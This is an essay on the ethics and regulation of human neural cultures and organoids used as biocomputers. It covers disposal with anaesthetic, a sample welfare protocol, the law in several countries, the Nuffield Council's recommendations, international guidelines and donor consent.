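Propofol is a better choice than ketamine because people can have vivid experiences under ketamine. The Debrief reports that the company Bexorg uses propofol to keep donated human brains electrically silent in a BrainEx system, and considers them unconscious for that reason. But UCLA BSCRC's *Stem cell-derived brain models offer a new window into how anesthesia works* points out that scientists still don't fully understand how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Staff should therefore check that firing has stopped rather than trust the dose. Even then, eight electrodes could miss activity elsewhere in an organoid. Slight cooling alone is not a safe substitute for an anaesthetic, since it was part of the treatment that made the ferret slices behave more like waking cortex.

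After that, the laboratory can dispose of the tissue as it would other human cells. Any further duty is to the donor. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference noted that people who support stem cell research might still object to having their cells used in a computer, for religious reasons or out of concern for the dignity of human neural tissue. Some might fear that an organoid would keep their memories, which is scientifically implausible but could still distress them. The participants did not agree on how specific consent should be. A sensible minimum would be to tell new donors that their cells could become part of a computer and to explain how the laboratory would destroy the cells.

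### A protocol for one rack

Suppose a laboratory runs a rack of 20 flat human neural cultures for remote users. The table gives a short protocol and the basis for each measure. The laboratory invented the 500-hour limit, the three-day trigger and the ten-minute check.

| Measure | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use cells only from donors who agreed to computing | Respect for human tissue | Some donors would refuse |
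| Test programs on simulated neurons first | Precaution | Fewer hours of training for living cells |
| Block pulses that leave charge behind | Evidence | The charge can damage tissue |
| Limit sessions to one hour until tests show that longer ones are safe | Evidence | DishBrain's cultures did not tolerate much longer sessions |
| Limit each culture to 500 hours of training a year | Precaution | Limits the harm if training feels bad |
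| Ask users to justify random noise as feedback | Precaution | *Playing Brains* argues that such noise could feel bad to more complex tissue |
| Log all stimulation, faults and stated purposes | Precaution | Allows staff to trace harm that researchers discover later |
| Review any culture that reaches one year, or that alternates between two states for three days without stimulation | Precaution | Either could mean that the tissue has changed |
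| Before disposal, give propofol and confirm ten minutes of silence | Precaution | Reduces the risk of a bad experience during death |
| Dispose of cells in the way the donor accepted | Respect for human tissue | Keeps the promise made to the donor |

The 500-hour limit allows up to 10,000 hours of training a year across the rack. A project like the grid-world one, whose cultures averaged about 150 hours each, would fit easily. A company that sold computing around the clock would lose most of its capacity, since 500 hours is a small part of the 8,760 in a year. For flat cultures, which are very unlikely to feel anything, that company could reasonably raise the limit and keep the cheaper precautions.

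Suppose one culture begins to alternate between slow bursts and irregular firing twice a day, and the pattern continues for three days without stimulation. The operator pauses the culture's training and finds that the change always follows a delivery of fresh medium. Staff move the deliveries by four hours, and the firing pattern shifts by the same amount. The medium is therefore the likely cause, and the outside reviewers allow training to resume. If the pattern had kept its old timing and appeared in the other 19 cultures as well, the reviewers would have had reason to keep the whole rack paused and investigate further.

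## Which laws and ethical standards apply now?

A laboratory that ran human neural cultures with no welfare protocol would probably break no law, provided it had obtained the cells properly. Tissue law protects the people who donate cells and controls how institutions store the cells, while animal law protects living animals. A human culture on a chip is neither a donor nor an animal, so in most countries neither kind of law protects the culture itself.

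Ishida and colleagues say the gap exists because lawmakers had clear categories in mind: human subjects, animal subjects, human tissue and inanimate research materials. Organoids don't fit neatly into any of them. If the law treated an organoid as a human subject, human rights protections would restrict nearly everything a laboratory does with it. If the law treated it as tissue instead, most of the legal questions would concern the donor.

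### Where British law stops

The Human Tissue Act 2004 followed scandals over organs that institutions had kept without proper consent. It requires consent in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for storing and using human cells in research, and the Human Tissue Authority licenses the places that do so. Section 53 covers any material that includes human cells, apart from eggs and sperm, but excludes material created outside the human body. A company that takes a blood sample therefore needs the donor's consent. Once the blood cells have become a stem cell line, the Act covers neither the line nor any neurons grown from it.

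The UK fertility regulator's authority over an embryo ends when scientists break it up to make a cell line, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. A committee at the UK Stem Cell Bank then reviews projects that use the line, but the bank is not a statutory regulator. Scientists do not have to deposit lines made from skin or blood with the bank.

In Britain, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 covers living vertebrates other than humans, and living cephalopods such as octopuses. The institution, the researcher and the project each need a licence, and a local welfare body reviews the project first. The Act does not cover a dish of neurons from any species, because the dish is not a living animal. It also does not cover insects, such as a cockroach with electrodes in its antennae, even though the evidence that insects are sentient is among the best for any biocomputing component.

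An organoid comes under animal law only when someone transplants it into a protected animal, and the law then protects the animal. The Home Office's 2016 guidance on such transplants relies on a report from 2011, two years before scientists first described neural organoids by that name. The guidance calls for extra scrutiny of research that might make an animal's brain work in a more "human-like" way, but doesn't define the phrase.

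In Britain, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 extended legal recognition of sentience to crabs, lobsters and octopuses, although no one was certain that they could feel. Their inclusion followed a review that judged the evidence against eight criteria. Parliament could do something similar for organoids. But the Act concerns animals, and the committee it created reviews government policy, so adding organoids to it would not by itself regulate experiments.

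British law does more to protect a company's organoid invention than to protect the tissue itself. An inventor can patent an organoid made from reprogrammed adult cells if it meets the usual tests, such as being new and having an industrial use, but can't patent an invention that requires destroying human embryos.

### The same gap elsewhere

For the European Union, *Charting bioethical frontiers* (Zhou, Lei and Han, 2025) lists the data protection regulation, the clinical trials regulation and the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and biomedicine. These rules protect donors, patients and future generations. EU law on animal experiments, like the British Act, covers living vertebrates and cephalopods, so neither covers a neural culture.

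Germany has especially strict rules on embryos. Creating one for research is a crime, and scientists may import embryonic stem cell lines only if they were made before 1 May 2007. Neither restriction applies to stem cells made from adult skin or blood, which biocomputer makers can use instead. Germany's national academy, the Leopoldina, considers current regulation adequate for research on organoids in dishes, but wants specialised review before organoids are transplanted into an animal's brain.

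In the United States, the rules depend largely on who pays. Federal money can't support research that creates or destroys embryos, and projects funded by the National Institutes of Health go through several committees. Organoids made from reprogrammed adult cells are otherwise largely unregulated at federal level, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. A company with private investors can do work that federal agencies would refuse to fund. The National Science Foundation, which has put millions of dollars into biocomputing, could attach conditions to its funding.

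Australia, where Cortical Labs is based, updated its national statement on research ethics in 2023. Zhou and colleagues report that the statement requires two approvals for organoids derived from embryos and restricts mixtures of human and animal cells. Cultures grown from blood or skin would not need those two approvals. The statement concerns research, so it may not cover someone who rents a culture to play a video game.

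FinalSpark works under Swiss law. Switzerland's Human Research Act covers research on disease and on the structure and function of the human body, and it exempts anonymised biological material. A computing study using neurons from a commercial cell line might fall outside the Act, either because it isn't research of that kind or because the cells count as anonymised material. Swiss animal welfare law covers vertebrates and some invertebrates, and an organoid is neither.

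American, European and British authorities are encouraging wider use of organoids to reduce animal testing. The amount of neural tissue in laboratories is therefore likely to grow before any law regulates how it is treated.

### China's organoid guidelines

China has gone further than the others. On 29 April 2025, a subcommittee of its National Science and Technology Ethics Committee issued the *Human Organoid Research Ethical Guidelines*, which the Nuffield Council believes are the first ethics guidelines specifically for organoids. The guidelines set out five principles and eight general requirements, with special provisions for neural organoids, embryo models and animals that carry human organoids.

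Several of the guidelines' requirements would directly affect a biocomputer. An ethics committee reviewing neural organoids must include relevant experts, such as neurobiologists. Researchers need state-accredited training and must ask donors for consent again if the research purpose changes. The guidelines also classify electrical recordings from organoids as sensitive health information. A biocomputer's output consists of such recordings, so an operator that followed this rule might have to protect every answer it sent to a customer as health information.

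It is less clear how strict the guidelines are about consciousness. Zhou and colleagues write that the guidelines impose real-time monitoring of electrical activity and "complexity caps", but later in the same article they say that the guidelines call only for "strengthening ethical review" and "dynamic monitoring of consciousness risks", with no numerical threshold. The second description is more reliable because it quotes the guidelines. The Nuffield Council also describes monitoring by several methods, but it relied on the same article, so its account does not independently confirm the first description.

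According to the commentary, the guidelines are also legally enforceable, though their enforcement needs strengthening. An inspector would find it hard to show that a laboratory had broken a rule that contains no numbers. But the guidelines seem to be changing what institutions do. Several leading Chinese universities have revised their review procedures, and some grant applications must now include an appendix showing compliance.

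In their commentary, Zhou and colleagues propose closer review of any organoid that produces strong, synchronised waves at 60 to 100 cycles per second for more than three seconds. This threshold would work badly in a biocomputer, because an engineer could produce such a rhythm just by sending pulses at that rate. They also recommend checking electrical activity against gene activity, the structure of connections and coordinated firing across the network. Those checks would reduce false alarms, but they measure how mature the tissue is rather than whether it feels anything.

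### Why the Nuffield Council advised against a new law

In a May 2026 report, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics described a broad scientific consensus that today's organoids are not capable of even rudimentary sentience. It called them models of brain tissue, not brains. The Council knew of no other evidence that they needed statutory protection, so it concluded that amending primary legislation now would be premature and disproportionate.

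The Council also had practical reasons to wait. Parliament changes laws slowly, and a law written for one technology might soon be obsolete or might miss a related technology that raises the same problems. But waiting is also risky, because a troubling experiment could provoke a hasty law. The Council therefore wants the government to prepare flexible ways of regulating new biotechnologies and to keep reviewing whether a law on organoids is needed.

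This is reasonable for tissue that probably feels nothing, as long as someone notices if the tissue changes. At present, nobody is in a good position to notice. British researchers don't have to register basic organoid research even with their own institutions. Several of the Council's nine recommendations try to fix this or otherwise bear on welfare:

- An alliance of regulators, funders, tissue banks and scientists should write guidance that defines sentience in organoids and identifies features or experimental steps that may indicate it.
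- Every research institution, including commercial ones, should log its organoid projects and update the entry when plans change.
- Tissue banks, funders, research institutions and regulators should discuss collecting this information centrally.
- The Home Office should update its guidance on animals that carry human tissue.

Finding one of the indicators would lead to closer ethical review but would not by itself require the work to stop. The Council thinks tissue might be more likely to become a sentience candidate if it had a more complex structure or if a computer let it interact with its surroundings. The purpose of the research could also matter, for example if a team set out to reproduce responses to pain. A reviewer using this approach would have to consider both what the tissue contains and what a closed loop with a computer adds.

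The Council says that biocomputing research is at an early stage and is controversial. Some scientists think the phrase "organoid intelligence" misleads the public. Others fear that exaggerated claims will provoke restrictions broad enough to hold back medical research. The Council warns that private companies may not have established ethics review, and wants the new guidance to be useful to them.

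Guidance on organoids may not cover the best-known biocomputers. The Council's definition of an organoid excludes flat cultures such as DishBrain, and China's guidelines also concern organoids, so a company could keep its cultures flat and say that neither document applied to it. Excluding flat cultures is sensible for now because they are the tissue least likely to feel anything. It would be harder to justify if companies made them much more complex, since Ishida and colleagues regard the differences between flat and three-dimensional tissue as a matter of degree.

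Work on the guidance has begun. In July 2026, the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026) reported that interested groups had met and agreed to form the alliance, with the Nuffield Council coordinating it. The guidance will probably cover what organoids can do, what sentience means and how to monitor research. The Association supports the Council's view that Britain needs no new primary legislation yet. The announcement gives no deadline. No biocomputing company is named in the announcement or in the Council's list of suggested members, and the alliance will need some of these companies to take part if its rules are to work on a commercial platform.

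### International standards

The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes the most widely used guidelines. They are not law, but university committees use them, journals check that papers comply, and many funders require or encourage compliance. The society concludes that nothing yet suggests consciousness or pain perception in organoids, but it asks researchers to stay aware of issues that could arise as tissue matures or as laboratories join organoids together.

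The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research sort research into categories, from work that a laboratory only has to report to work that nobody should do. According to the report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference, laboratories only have to report organoid research done in a dish, however complex the tissue. An assembloid with a working brainstem would face the same requirement as a small ball of cortex. The society has substantially revised the guidelines only three times in 18 years, and the 2021 version did not fully cover assembloids. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the society was preparing another update for 2026.

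The slow pace of such revisions was one reason for the Asilomar meeting, which brought together scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers in California. One working group complained: "We don't know how much neural organoid research is being done." The participants agreed on three urgent needs: continuous monitoring of the field, better communication with the public, and guidance broad enough to anticipate problems. They wanted an international system to do five jobs:

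1. Watch publications, conferences and funding for new capabilities.
2. Bring scientists and other interested groups together regularly.
3. Write practical guidance.
4. Advise local review committees on difficult cases.
5. Study public attitudes and help people discuss the research.

They did not settle whether a new organisation or an existing one, such as the World Health Organization, should do this. Nor did they decide who would fund it or to whom it would answer. Most working groups preferred guidance to binding rules. Sergiu Pasca, Paola Arlotta and other scientists, ethicists and lawyers similarly called that month in *Science* for a lasting international effort to monitor the field and help steer it.

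The meeting proposed drafting guidelines next, as part of a process lasting two to three years. The planned topics include transplants into animals, donor consent and the risk of misuse, but not the welfare of tissue in a dish. Putting animals first makes sense because they can already suffer. But thresholds for sentience are left to academic discussion, so a company that wants to know when to stop training its tissue could wait a long time for an answer.

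Voluntary guidance also needs some way to make people follow it. The participants suggested that journals could require proof of ethics review, funders could make compliance a condition of grants, and professional societies could expect it of their members. These methods suit university scientists but would have much less effect on a company that sells computing time, since its income may not depend on journals, grants or a professional society.

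The Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, whose recommendations Ishida and colleagues published in April 2026, pays more attention to the organoids themselves. Its members met in Singapore in November 2024 and generally agreed that an organoid able to feel pain would deserve some moral consideration. They recommend thinking now about the welfare interests of future sentient organoids. They would base the rules on those for animal experiments but allow for differences, since a sentient organoid would be a new kind of thing. They also want policymakers to compare organoids with animals, isolated brains and AI systems so that the rules for all of them are consistent.

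The group did not decide whether countries need a statute or only guidelines, or how the law should define an organoid. It also chose not to discuss computer-connected organoids in detail, because it wanted to establish the basic principles first. That order is reasonable for an academic debate, but biocomputers were already on sale when the recommendations appeared, and one of the joint first authors worked for a company that sells them.

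### What research committees review

Until new guidance arrives, most decisions about neural tissue fall to local committees, and each has a limited job.

| Committee | What it examines | Does a human culture on a chip come before it? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board (US) | Consent and the protection of human subjects | Mainly when researchers collect cells from donors |
| Animal care and use committee (US) | Pain, distress and humane endpoints in living animals | Only if the team also uses animals |
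| Stem cell research oversight committee (some US institutions) | Ethical issues in stem cell research | Possibly, but the international guidelines ask only for a report |
| UK Stem Cell Bank steering committee | Projects that use embryonic stem cell lines | Only if the cells came from an embryo |

None of these committees has the job of assessing the tissue's welfare. They also review one project at a time, so they can't easily see a gradual trend across many laboratories. The Nuffield Council heard that people who make decisions about organoid research don't always feel confident doing so. A systematic review, *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research*, proposes eight topics for committees to cover, including limits on how researchers may use organoids. It also treats the lack of defined thresholds for consciousness as a gap in existing guidelines.

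Cloud access makes committee review even less likely. Suppose a student at a British university rents an hour on a culture in another country and trains it to play a game. The student doesn't collect or store human cells or use a living animal, so neither of the main British Acts applies. The university may never hear about the project. If it had adopted the Nuffield Council's recommendation, it would log the project, at least if the tissue was an organoid. A hobbyist doing the same from home would have no institution to keep a log, and the provider's terms of use may be the only rules about how to treat the tissue.

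It is also unclear which country's standards should apply. China's guidelines require an international collaboration to satisfy the rules of every country involved. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the country where the cells came from should set the rules on consent, and the country where the experiment takes place should oversee it. A biocomputer would then be overseen by the country where the dish is located, whose inspectors could visit the machine and check its records. But a company could put its machines wherever the rules were weakest, and Ishida and colleagues warn that differences between national laws already encourage such choices.

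### What donors agreed to

Donor consent could limit biocomputing more than any welfare rule does now. British donors usually give generic consent, which allows many kinds of future research. The Nuffield Council notes that biocomputing would have been hard to foresee even a few years ago. Someone who donated skin for medical research ten years ago may have agreed to a form that technically allows biocomputing without imagining that use.

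Asking past donors for consent again is difficult because cell lines can last indefinitely and institutions don't routinely keep information about who supplied them. Donors who can be found may not want to be contacted. A donor may also object too late, because withdrawing consent has little practical effect once a laboratory has turned the sample into a cell line. China's rule on asking for consent again would therefore be much easier to apply to new donors than to existing lines.

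Research on what donors want is mixed. In a public consultation across several European countries, most participants wanted some restrictions on broad consent. In a British consultation, some participants saw such restrictions as a possible barrier to taking part. The Nuffield Council recommends that consent forms mention organoids wherever institutions can realistically foresee using the cells to make them. It advises covering subjects that donors may care about, such as commercial use and animal research. Computing should be added to these examples, since companies already sell computing that uses living neural tissue and some donors would object.

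Tissue banks can also refuse requests. The Council says they should not supply projects abroad that would be illegal in Britain or fall short of accepted British ethical standards. A bank could use this rule to turn down an overseas biocomputing company, but Britain has not yet agreed on ethical standards for biocomputing. Until it does, a bank's best guide is the donor's consent form. If the form limits the cells to medical research, the bank should not supply them for a commercial computer.

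### Checking what developers promise

Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs has co-signed principles for developers that are stricter than the law. Ishida and colleagues, including Kagan, argue that researchers should measure morally relevant traits as they develop new types of organoid, and should need a stronger justification as tissue gets closer to sentience. Kagan's signature does not bind Cortical Labs, so the company would have to adopt the principles before anyone could hold it to them. The paper by Ishida and colleagues is also mainly about organoids, while Cortical Labs uses flat cultures.

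An outsider could then ask for evidence that it was keeping its word.

| Principle | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Measure morally relevant traits as tissue changes | Published results for each new type of tissue, including negative ones |
| Justify work more strongly as tissue gets closer to sentience | Written decisions by outside reviewers, including any refusals |
| Inform donors clearly | The consent form behind each cell line in use |
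| Avoid hype | Advertising that matches the company's scientific papers |

The company should choose its measurements in advance and let the outside reviewers examine raw recordings, because they could learn little from the company's summary about what it had left out.

FinalSpark has some experience judging projects, because it chooses which academics get free access. If it also asked paying customers to state their purpose, an outside reviewer could compare a sample of those statements with the stimulation logs.

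Universities could press for such evidence when they buy access, since a large customer can write a right of inspection into its contract without waiting for a new law. This would work better for cloud services than for machines sold outright. An operator that keeps the tissue on its own premises can record every pulse, but a laboratory that buys a CL1, for about $35,000, can grow its own cells and run them out of the manufacturer's sight. The buyer would then have to keep the records, and the manufacturer could make this a condition of sale.
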